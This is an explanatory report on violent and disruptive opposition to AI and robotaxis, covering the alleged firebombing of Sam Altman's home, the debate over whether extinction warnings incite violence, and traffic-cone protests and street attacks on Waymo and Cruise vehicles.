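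On 12 April a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama. There were also reports that day of shots near Altman's house, but Moreno-Gama was already in custody and cannot have fired them. The FBI's affidavit, sworn a day later, does not mention the shots, and no known court record or police statement links them to an anti-AI motive. There is no good reason yet to count them as a second attack by someone who feared AI.

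### The charges and his mental health

| | California case | Federal case |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | Eight, including attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, and attempted arson | Attempted destruction of property by explosives; possession of an unregistered firearm |
| Possible sentence | 19 years to life | 5 to 20 years on the first charge; up to 10 on the second |
| Plea | Not guilty, on 5 May 2026 | None reported |
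| Latest known step | Preliminary hearing set for 19 August 2026 | First appearance on 1 May; preliminary hearing set for 12 May |

In the federal case, the affidavit applies the firearm charge to the firebomb, not to the gun from the hotel. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm.

Neither federal charge is a terrorism charge. Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quoted him without that condition, which made it sound as though he had already decided.

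His lawyers have argued mostly about his state of mind and the severity of the charges. Diamond Ward, his public defender in the state case, called the attack "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Prosecutors argued at the same hearing that he was dangerous and should stay in custody, and the judge agreed, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. The only damage at the house was to a gate, which supports Ward's argument. But attempted murder depends on intent, and a jury would find it very hard to ignore a signed statement that he had tried to kill Altman.

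Ward described her client as a young man with autism and a history of mental illness who was in an acute crisis. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said there was no evidence of such problems and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

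Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that on 5 May the judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. By July the court had heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving care. The defence was seeking diversion in June, but ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that it later paused the effort.

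Jenkins's claim that there was no evidence of illness looks wrong given the diagnosis. The defendant could still have meant to kill, because a person with psychosis can form a plan and carry it out. A judge was due to decide at the preliminary hearing in August whether the state had enough evidence for a trial. No outcome or federal indictment seems to have been reported.

### His tie to PauseAI and the groups' responses

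PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its public forum on Discord, a chat service, about two years before the attack and had posted about 34 messages there. None contained an explicit call to violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous". The figures come from PauseAI, which had reason to play down the connection, but it volunteered that a message had been flagged.

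He had some connection with the movement but was not a PauseAI organiser. He spent some of his time among people who believe AI could kill everyone. Ward cited this in his favour, saying he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger. If so, he either changed his mind about peaceful measures before he wrote the document or concealed what he thought. Nobody has published enough of his writing to show which.

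The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, condemned the attack the same day. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that neither violence nor intimidation belonged in the debate over AI, according to the Associated Press. PauseAI also condemned the attack. Stop AI, which also had to account for Kirchner, posted on X on 14 April that neither of its founders was still a member, Goldman reports. Discord banned Moreno-Gama for his alleged actions off the platform.

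Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. In the same post, he partly agreed with the people who warn about extinction instead of blaming them for the attack, writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He also asked for calmer language and "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

### Do warnings of extinction lead to violence?

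Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* appeared after Kirchner vanished and before the attack on Altman's home. It presents Kirchner's case as a warning about the culture of "AI doomerism" and calls on readers to face the social pressures that "turn abstract fears of technology into real-world threats". The worry is that people who believe a few identifiable individuals are about to kill everyone on Earth may come to see stopping them by force as self-defence, even if the speaker who persuaded them never mentioned violence.

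Some activists use language that listeners could easily take as a justification for violence. When David Krueger spoke before Kaufmyn's trial of a gun to everyone's head, he was asking for non-violent action, but most people think that someone with a gun to his head is entitled to fight back. Critics also cite a 2023 Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was writing about states enforcing an international agreement, which is very different from a young man with a firebomb, but a frightened reader may not make that distinction.

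Moreno-Gama's case supports the critics better than Kirchner's. In the document attributed to him, the phrase "our impending extinction" comes directly after a confession to attempted murder. Kirchner's break with Stop AI began with a dispute over money, and there is no proof that he planned to attack anyone.

Research on terrorism suggests that mental illness alone is too simple an explanation of why Moreno-Gama acted. Emily Corner and Paul Gill's *A False Dichotomy?* (2015) found that the odds of mental illness were more than 13 times higher for terrorists who acted alone than for those who belonged to groups. As the title implies, Corner and Gill thought it a mistake to treat illness and ideology as rival explanations. If Ward is right about the psychosis, it may help explain why Moreno-Gama acted when nearly everyone who shares his fears does not, but it does not explain why he chose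 the head of an AI company. His beliefs about AI are the obvious explanation for that choice.

It is harder to say how much blame the warnings deserve. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, two psychologists who study radicalisation, separate extreme opinions from extreme actions because the great majority of people with extreme opinions never do anything violent. The anti-AI movement fits that pattern so far, since its marches in 2026 passed without reported violence. But a low rate of violence is only partly reassuring when the audience is very large. If one in ten million of the 100 million people who saw Jacob Coxon's resignation posts took them as a reason to kill, there would be ten attackers.

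Activists answer, first, that a true warning is not incitement. They are clearly right about the law. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Saying that AI could kill everyone, or even that it will, falls far short of that standard.

The moral version of this reply is also strong, because nobody thinks a doctor should keep quiet about an epidemic in case a patient attacks the laboratory that caused it. But it depends on the warning being true, or at least reasonable to believe, which the two sides dispute. A person who says death is certain when the evidence supports only a serious risk adds to the danger without informing anybody. If warnings of extinction are reckless, the critics' charge also applies to Altman, the target of the attack, who has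 made some of the best-known ones.

The second reply is that violence would fail by the activists' own reasoning. They believe competition drives the companies, so if OpenAI's chief executive were killed, the company would appoint another and carry on, and its rivals would not slow down. Governments would also be less willing to listen to anyone who talked about extinction. Activists want a treaty, and nobody has explained how murdering executives would bring one about.

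This argument seems correct, and it is a better answer than saying that violence is wrong, because it can appeal to someone who already believes that the stakes outweigh ordinary morality. But it works only on a person who thinks it through. Moreno-Gama may even have anticipated the objection in his document. He allegedly listed many names and called on others to follow him, so he apparently didn't expect one man's death to stop AI. A wider campaign of murder would still fail for much the same reasons, since companies in other countries would keep training models, but an argument about strategy is unlikely to persuade someone in the middle of a psychosis.

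Research on protest gives the activists some support. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that non-violent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Most of the campaigns aimed to bring down a government or drive out an occupier, so the result applies only loosely to a movement that wants a treaty on computer chips.

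The third reply is that organised, non-violent groups give frightened people something better to do. Neither case supports this well. Kirchner had more of an outlet than almost anyone, since he helped found a group and joined its blockades, and he allegedly gave up on non-violence because it wasn't working fast enough. Moreno-Gama had found PauseAI's forum two years before the attack. But cases like these are bound to make the groups look bad, because the people a group has calmed down never make the news, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

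Kirchner's case shows that such groups can also alert the police to a member who may be dangerous. Hall and the others knew him, noticed that he had changed and told the police within days. *Bombing Alone* (2014), by Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, examined 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly alone and found that in 64% of cases family or friends knew beforehand that the person intended to commit such an act. People close to a would-be attacker are therefore often the only ones who can raise the alarm. Stop AI could do this because its members met in person. On a forum where someone posts three times every two months, other users can hardly notice that his mental state is getting worse, because they see only what he writes, which in this case amounted to one ambiguous message.

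The groups have the most control over their wording. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages with or without mildly violent metaphors, such as talk of fighting. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. Supporting violence in a survey is very different from throwing a bomb, but both men here were in their twenties. Given this result, it seems sensible that PauseAI US turns away signs with blood on them.

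It also makes the international PauseAI's quarrel with PauseAI US easier to understand. Calling an attack on someone's character "violence" stretches the word. But calling the people who build AI murderers gives a frightened person somebody to attack, and a movement can say that the technology may kill everyone without doing that.

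## Traffic cones on robotaxis in San Francisco

In July 2023, the year before Stop AI was founded, an anonymous anti-car group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on driverless Cruise and Waymo taxis in San Francisco to make them stop. This remains the only sustained campaign that activists are known to have run to disrupt robotaxis. The group's members talked about buses, bicycles and police cameras rather than human extinction.

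### The Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel had staged street stunts before. According to Mission Local (2023), it first got attention in 2021, when San Francisco wanted to open the Great Highway to cars. The next year its members blocked vehicles parked in bike lanes, holding signs that read "So sorry, just a minute", like the notes some drivers leave on their windscreens. They also made signs for hard-to-spot bus stops, but the city's transit agency later took down many of the signs.

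In Disconnect's *Stopping robotaxis with traffic cones*, a member recalls that the group got the idea for coning when a few of them saw a disabled robotaxi with a cone on it during Critical Mass, a regular group bicycle ride. They had been looking for a way to protest against driverless cars, and coning looked striking and anyone could do it. On 5 July 2023, they announced a "Week of Cone". The California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that licenses passenger services, was due to vote on 13 July on letting Cruise and Waymo expand.

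A Mission Local reporter went out with four members on the night of 8 July. They rode bicycles with cones in the baskets and stopped three cars before giving up at 11 p.m. On their best night that week they stopped about ten. One of their posts had been viewed 4.6 million times by then, and some 35 news outlets had asked for interviews, including Fox News, which they turned down twice. One member thought the stunt was popular because a cone made the car look like a unicorn, which even people who like robotaxis find funny.

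### Why a driverless car stops for a cone

Cones usually mark roadworks, a crash or a hole in the road. If driving software wrongly ignores one, somebody could die, whereas stopping unnecessarily usually causes a delay of a few minutes. Engineers therefore make the software stop when the situation is unclear. A human driver would get out and remove a cone from the bonnet, but an empty robotaxi has to wait for someone to come.

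Ziwen Wan, a computer science doctoral student who had studied the problem, gave roughly this explanation in *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), an NPR story published by KQED. He had worked with open-source data rather than Cruise's or Waymo's, and neither company answered NPR's questions about why a cone stopped its cars. Waymo told Mission Local that the activists misunderstood how its vehicles operate, but the cones did stop the vehicles.

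A car that stops in a traffic lane can hold up a bus or an ambulance, so stopping is not always safe. The caution that made coning possible probably also caused some of the blockages that Safe Street Rebel complained about.

The group added to those blockages. CarExpert's *Activists' simple solution to stopping autonomous vehicles* pointed out that some coned cars were sitting in the middle of the street, which was one of the activists' own complaints about robotaxis. Cruise had to retrieve 177 stalled cars between January and 18 July 2023, and Waymo 58 between January and the end of June, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). Together, the companies retrieved a little over one car a day, so on its best night the group stopped about as many cars as they normally retrieved in eight days. Its members said that company staff could arrive within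 ten minutes. But the fire chief complained that the companies took too long to collect stalled cars, and if she was right, a coned car could be in the way for longer than the activists assumed.

### What the activists objected to

Safe Street Rebel's main objection was to cars in general. It campaigns for "car-free spaces, transit equity, and the end of car dominance", as quoted in Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans*. The member who spoke to Disconnect wanted more bike lanes, more pedestrian streets and free public transport, and said that all cars are bad, with or without a human driver. The member also recalled that Uber and Lyft had promised less traffic a decade earlier, and blamed them for most of the increase in the city's congestion since then. Cruise and Waymo were now making similar promises, and the regulator seemed to believe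 them without proof.

Safe Street Rebel also objected to surveillance, since robotaxis film the streets as they drive. In a post during the Week of Cone, the group complained that journalists were mostly ignoring "one of the biggest problems" and cited San Francisco police training materials. The post described a future in which a company's cars could follow someone from home to a protest or an abortion clinic.

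Another grievance was the lack of local consent. Cruise and Waymo were trying out a new technology on public streets under state permits, and the city could not refuse them. "We as a city did not consent to this," the activist told Disconnect. The NPR story on KQED's site connects this grievance with earlier San Francisco protests in which people blockaded Google's commuter buses and threw rental scooters into the bay.

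The best-documented complaint was about emergency vehicles. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, said in July 2023 that her department had logged 66 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022 and that they were becoming more frequent. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes her as saying that the cars had run over fire hoses, blocked fire engines and driven into active fire scenes. The activist wrongly told Disconnect that all 66 had happened in 2023, but most of the incidents were recent. According to Axios, fire officials had counted 55 that year by early August. The city's transport agency had recorded nearly 600 incidents since June 2022, ranging from unexpected stops to collisions.

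The campaigners said little about AI itself. The activist called driverless cars "an existential threat", by which PauseAI and Stop AI usually mean extinction, but was referring to a threat to the city's climate goals, its plans for public transport and its target of no pedestrian deaths. Members told Mission Local that people should choose which technologies they want in their society, and the surveillance post mentions "surveillance robots". None of these statements mentions superintelligence, human extinction or a pause in training AI.

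Safe Street Rebel's members could easily have borrowed arguments about the risks of AI. The open letter calling for a pause was four months old, the heads of the big AI companies had publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction weeks before, and some of the group's members were tech workers. The group may have thought the subject irrelevant, or found blocked buses a more persuasive argument. Either way, it wanted fewer cars, whether or not a human was driving them.

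### The vote and the loss of Cruise's permits

The commission postponed its vote from 13 July to 10 August. Safe Street Rebel called the delay "a sign that our campaign is working", but there is no evidence that the cones caused it. The commission then approved both companies' applications by three votes to one.

The vote let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023), both companies could give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, day or night, before the vote. Cruise could also charge for driverless rides in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., while Waymo could charge only if a safety driver was in the car. The vote therefore changed less than many people thought, including the activist who told Disconnect that it would let the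 cars carry passengers at all hours instead of only at night. The right to charge still mattered a good deal, since no company will keep adding cars to a service that it has to give away.

The activists had better support for their claim that the regulator lacked proof. Commissioner John Reynolds said in the statement announcing the approval that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers, though he believed they could make roads safer. A group of disability advocates had urged the commission to approve Waymo's permit, saying driverless taxis would give disabled people more independence.

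San Francisco's government kept fighting the decision and asked the commission to suspend both approvals because of the harm it expected, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The same month, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made Cruise halve its fleet.

Cruise lost its permits because of another crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets, threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian, detected a collision and tried to pull over, dragging the person about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but here it may have made the injuries worse. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the DMV accused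 Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October because, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the cars were unsafe, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and its testing put the public at unreasonable risk. The DMV did not list cones or protests among its reasons. The Public Utilities Commission then suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers.

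Safe Street Rebel can take credit for publicizing the vote. Its member told Disconnect that most people had not known it was happening, and the cones made it international news. Some of those who testified on 10 August may have come because of the cones. But the fire chief, the transport agency and the city attorney had all independently raised the same safety problems, with records to support them, and had failed to stop the approval. The campaign probably had no effect on Cruise's permits. Cruise would very likely have kept its cars on the road that autumn if the crash had not happened, or if the company had told the DMV everything about it.

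Waymo kept growing. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, reports that Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, provides more than 400,000 trips a week. It also reports that critics still object to congestion, surveillance and damage to public transport, much as Safe Street Rebel did in 2023, and warns that a single private company could dominate urban transport and abuse its position. That became more likely when Cruise, Waymo's main rival, left the market.

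### Is coning a crime?

Safe Street Rebel was unsure whether coning robotaxis was legal. Members admitted to Mission Local that the cones were legally "more edgy" than their earlier protests, and they would speak to NPR only anonymously. Mission Local asked the San Francisco police whether coning was a crime but had received no answer by the time it published. No member is known to have been prosecuted for it.

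Waymo called placing cones on its cars vandalism. California's vandalism law requires someone to deface, damage or destroy property, and the offence becomes more serious at $400 of damage. Safe Street Rebel told people to put the cone down gently and said it wasn't damaging anything. A vandalism charge looks weak if the cone leaves no scratch on the bonnet.

Other laws fit better. A reader of Mission Local pointed to the state's Vehicle Code, which forbids tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent, even if it isn't damaged. Deliberately disabling a car with a cone could well count as tampering. California also makes it a misdemeanour to obstruct anyone's free movement on a street wilfully and maliciously. That could apply even when the robotaxi is empty, because there may be people in the cars stuck behind it. Where the cones came from might also be a legal problem. Those used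 on 8 July were marked with the name of PG&E, a utility company, and the group joked that they had "migrated" from another part of the city.

In August 2025 San Francisco prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man with vandalising several Waymos. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that in one incident he allegedly put a cone on a car's sensors. He is also accused of diving onto that car's bonnet and smashing parts of others. SVDaily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists four charges, all for vandalism, so a conviction would not establish whether carefully placing a cone is illegal.

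Waymo could sue instead, since interfering with someone else's property can be a civil wrong even when it is not a crime. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that the owner must show actual harm to the property or its use. Intel lost because a former employee's unwanted emails had not impaired its computers. Waymo would have a better case, because a coned taxi cannot work at all, but a lawyer would cost far more than ten minutes of lost fares. The company does sue over larger losses. In 2024 it sought about $271,000 from two people over slashed tyres and a rammed car, according to Dodds in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis*.

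Coning is therefore probably a minor offence in California, and the police would struggle to enforce the law against masked cyclists who leave within a minute. The secrecy also sets coning apart from civil disobedience. Safe Street Rebel took direct action and avoided being caught, whereas Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI stayed in front of OpenAI's door until the police came, and went to jail for it.

The more serious objection is that coning can strand or endanger people. The group told its followers to make sure a car was empty, but tinted windows make this hard to check at night. On 8 July its members tried to cone a Waymo with a woman inside, and she swore at them. Afterwards they agreed to call out "clear" once they were certain a car was empty. A passenger can normally get out, but perhaps into traffic and with masked strangers around the car. The group also avoided bus stops and the middle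 of intersections, and said it never took cones that were marking a hazard. Another reader asked how its members could know, since workers often put cones out for dangers that are hard to see.

These rules lowered the risk when four practised people followed them, but nobody could enforce them on the millions of others who had seen the posts. San Francisco's transport agency, which shared many of the group's complaints about robotaxis, said it did not endorse any action that might leave more of the cars disabled in the street.

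### Eggs in Denver and 50 Waymos on one street

Waymo started carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026. The company says the same man has since trapped its cars and thrown eggs at them about 30 times. According to the police report, he stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, sets out cones to keep it from moving and throws eggs, sometimes from his seat. The police have not publicly identified him.

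His motive is unknown. The Corolla belongs to a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease from, and Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* cites this as the reason he would be angry at driverless taxis. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, more cautiously suggests that he "could have a chip on his shoulder". Nobody has confirmed that he drives for Lyft, though a Lyft driver might well resent Waymo. Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones* calls the attacks "coordinated protests", but there is no sign that he coordinated them with anyone or has said what he is protesting.

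The Denver man also seems less careful than Safe Street Rebel about whether anyone is in the car. Jeff Hunley, who was riding in a Waymo when eggs began to hit it, said he was "more shocked than scared" and doubted that the man had noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

Waymo reported seven of the incidents to the police and asked for criminal charges. Prosecutors declined, saying the incidents had caused no damage and were therefore a civil matter, not a crime. After the case became national news, the district attorney's office said it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man responsible. He had still not been charged when Stumpf reported on the case on 3 December in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

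Reports differ on how much the damage cost Waymo. Jalopnik and Tangermann put the total at about $2,000, and Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) also gives about $2,000 for cleaning. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. Head Topics, summarising a Daily Mail story, breaks this down as about $800 for cleaning and up to $2,000 with labour and lost working time.

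These figures can't both be right. At $800 a car, 30 attacks would have cost $24,000. If the total was $2,000, each attack cost only about $67, which is very cheap for professionally cleaning egg off a car. Perhaps the $2,000 covers only the seven incidents that Waymo reported, at about $286 each, but that is a guess.

The difference could decide how serious any charge would be. Colorado grades criminal mischief by the value of the damage in a single episode. Damage under $300 is a petty offence, while $800 would be a misdemeanour and $2,000 a felony. Prosecutors would first have to accept that egg that washes off counts as damage. Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, thinks Waymo's losses probably qualify, according to Head Topics.

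Riley Walz, whom Hong (2026) describes as a prankster in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, stopped Waymos without touching them by getting 50 people to order one at the same moment on the same dead-end street in San Francisco. The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Hong treats the stunt as a security problem and compares it to flooding a website with requests until it stops working. Walz is not reported to have had any political demand.

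The participants had used the app much as any customer would, so vandalism and tampering laws would be hard to apply to them. Waymo could close their accounts or limit how many cars it sends to one street, but these measures wouldn't stop someone from putting a cone on a car, which doesn't require an account.

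## Street attacks on single robotaxis

In San Francisco and Los Angeles, people have smashed, stripped and burned single robotaxis, usually within minutes and sometimes with passengers inside. None of the attacks below is known to have been part of a campaign, and most of the attackers never gave a reason.

### The Chinatown fire

On the evening of 10 February 2024, people attacked an empty Waymo on Jackson Street in San Francisco's Chinatown, where crowds were celebrating the Lunar New Year. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) describes people surrounding the car and cheering as someone broke its windows with a skateboard. They sprayed graffiti on it, and then someone threw a firework through a window and set it alight. The fire department heard that about ten people had taken part, and nobody was hurt.

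The police treated the fire as arson. Investigators identified a 14-year-old boy as the suspect and searched his home on 27 March, and the district attorney filed charges, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024). Gizmodo reports that police suspected him of lighting and throwing the firework, but notes that a video shows many people damaging the car. A month before the search, police had arrested a man over several vehicle fires, including this one, according to Slashdot's *San Francisco Police Make Arrest In Waymo Chinatown Arson Case*. The later police update mentions only the boy. The outcome of his case does not seem to be public, which is normal for a juvenile case in California.

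The police gave no motive. In ABC7's *Waymo car set on fire, vandalized in San Francisco's Chinatown, video shows* (2024), Edwin Carungay, a witness, says there was "really no reason at all" for the crowd's rage and that people simply wanted to vandalise something. AsAmNews mentions the local football team's upcoming Super Bowl game as another reason for the excitement in the streets. Mollman found it hard to say whether a celebration had got out of hand or the crowd disliked robotaxis.

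Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* also called the motive unclear, but immediately discussed traffic jams, blocked emergency crews and the Cruise crash of the previous October. Many San Franciscans were angry about those things, and some of them may have been in the crowd, but there is no report of anyone there mentioning them. Celebrating crowds also burn vehicles that have drivers. People in San Francisco smashed and burned a city bus after the Giants won the World Series in 2012, so burning the Waymo does not by itself show that the crowd opposed robotaxis.

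### Three later attacks

At about 4 a.m. on 25 January 2025, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo that had stopped at a red light in Beverly Grove, Los Angeles. A man kicked the side of the car while another, in a ski mask, stood on its roof. The attack left the car with a missing door, broken windows and at least one flat tyre. Police made no arrests.

Fox 11's *Waymo vehicle vandalized during street takeover near Beverly Center* cited police as saying the attack was part of a street takeover, in which drivers seize a junction to perform stunts for a crowd. But a police spokesman said officers had found no evidence of one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles’ Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say* (2025). Neither report quotes anyone in the crowd or mentions a slogan. The simplest explanation is that a group was out smashing things at four in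 the morning, but without a suspect this is a guess.

The attacker gave a reason in only one of the four attacks, which took place in San Francisco in January 2026. Doug Fulop, a 37-year-old tech worker, was riding home in a Waymo with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of it, turned back and began screaming at them. Griffith, reporting for the New York Times, writes that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill the three of them for giving money to a robot. The attack lasted about six minutes. Some bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away. Griffith saw a police report that supported Fulop's account, but she mentions no arrest.

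Fulop thought the man was extremely angry at the car, not on drugs. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) calls him "unhinged" and, in a broader remark about such incidents, refers to "anti-AI rage". The man's own words show hostility to a machine, or at least to people who pay for one, but not the reason for it. He may have been thinking of taxi drivers' jobs or Google's profits, or he may have had no definite complaint.

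On the afternoon of 11 July 2026, a shirtless man climbed onto a Waymo at a busy junction on Sunset Boulevard in East Hollywood. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* describes bystanders' video of him pulling at a wiper and tearing pieces off the laser sensor on the roof. The windscreen is already shattered in the video. Police arrested a 39-year-old man on suspicion of vandalism. The newspaper dates the arrest to Sunday, but MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026), citing the police, dates the attack to Saturday.

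MyNewsLA called a shirtless man's attack on a Waymo a "man-versus-machine showdown". International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic* presented it as a sign of tension between the public and the industry, but acknowledged that his motive was unknown, as was whether anyone was in the car. He shouted at the car's sensor, which fits a grudge against the machine, but he also shouted at passing human drivers, so his anger may not have been specific to robotaxis.

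### Hostility, distress and ordinary crime

Some attackers have had clear reasons for hating self-driving cars. The best examples come from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo began testing vans in 2017 with a backup driver on board. One man threatened a van and its driver with a revolver, and told police that he hated self-driving vehicles because one of Uber's had killed a woman in nearby Tempe. Romero reports in *Atacan a vehículos autónomos* that another man tried to force the vans off the road with his Jeep after one nearly hit his 10-year-old son. Going by their stated reasons, both men thought the cars might kill someone on their own streets. The Daily Beast's *Arizonians Attack Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars in Protest* described the attacks more broadly, as a protest against the growing reach of artificial intelligence.

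Other cases look more like distress. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025), in August 2025 the man accused of putting a cone on a Waymo's sensors "yelled incoherently" at another Waymo with a passenger inside and stamped on the windscreen until it caved in. He was on release at the time in other felony cases, one of them over damage to another Waymo. If the allegations are true, he repeatedly attacked Waymo's cars, so he probably chose them deliberately. But his incoherent shouting is little evidence of his reasons, and it isn't enough to diagnose him.

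SFist writes that people who lash out at Waymos are often drunk or just angry. That is plausible for attacks on a Saturday night, but none of these reports gives evidence that a particular attacker had been drinking.

Some people who target robotaxis would probably have caused trouble anyway. Taggers painted three Waymos in one spree in September 2024, and days later men blocked a woman's robotaxi to get her phone number, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024). In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo and demanded that the passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. He took them for thieves. Robotaxis are easy targets for such people because they stop when someone stands in front of them and have no driver to object.

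A driver does not always deter a crowd, though. In July 2022, people jumped onto a Waymo in San Francisco's Mission District and spray-painted it while a human was driving it. InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California* describes them as a mob of skateboarders.

### Trapped in a car that will not move

A Waymo stops when a person is close by, and its software does not let a passenger climb into the driver's seat and take over, so passengers cannot drive away from an attack as a taxi driver usually can. Fulop and his companions called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing near it, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. Fulop thought getting out would be worse, because the man was trying the doors and threatening to kill them.

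Waymo generally advises passengers to call 911 or press the emergency button in its app. Its remote staff can help a car that is stuck at a broken traffic light or an obstruction, but they don't steer it like an ordinary driver. For serious problems, the company sends someone to drive the car, which is little help in an attack that lasts six minutes.

On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina District and attacked it for about ten minutes while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. One man grabbed the bumper, and remote support refused Watson's request to move the car while the men climbed on it and smashed its windows, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). Watson thought they would kill him. The glass may have cut him, and he later sought therapy.

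*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann 2026) adds that Watson could not even sound the horn. Waymo later refused to give him the car's video, saying he had no proper legal justification for asking. The police classed the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Seven months earlier, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had said that the company works with police to pursue people who attack its fleet (O'Kane 2025, *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*). Waymo can decide what to do about its own windscreen, but Watson was the one in danger and had little say in whether anyone investigated.

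Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, argues in Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* that the companies have replaced only part of a driver's job. He says a human driver is "the captain of the ship" and deals with whatever happens on board. He doubts that ordinary call-centre staff could drive a passenger to safety, because they would take too long to understand the scene. Trained crisis specialists with full control of the car might be able to, but the industry would then have to decide who is responsible if they hit somebody.

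The Autopian asks whether the law of self-defence could apply to a machine. A human driver who fears for his life may be justified in driving at an attacker. A company that put this into software would be deciding in advance when its cars may run someone over, and the software would sometimes misidentify a drunk leaning on the bonnet as an attacker. Robotaxis meet far more harmless pedestrians than attackers, so Waymo is probably right not to let them drive at people. But that doesn't explain why a passenger can't sound the horn, and it doesn't rule out letting the car back away when the road behind is clear.

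Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time, and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed. Sorman-Nilsson, by contrast, felt safer than he would have with a driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and he liked knowing that the cameras were recording. Amina Green, whom two men harassed in 2024 while her Waymo waited for them to move, felt "like a sitting duck", but she still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing, where drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. Jeff Hunley, whose Waymo was egged in Denver, told the New York Times that he "felt safe inside", according to Attack of the Fanboy.

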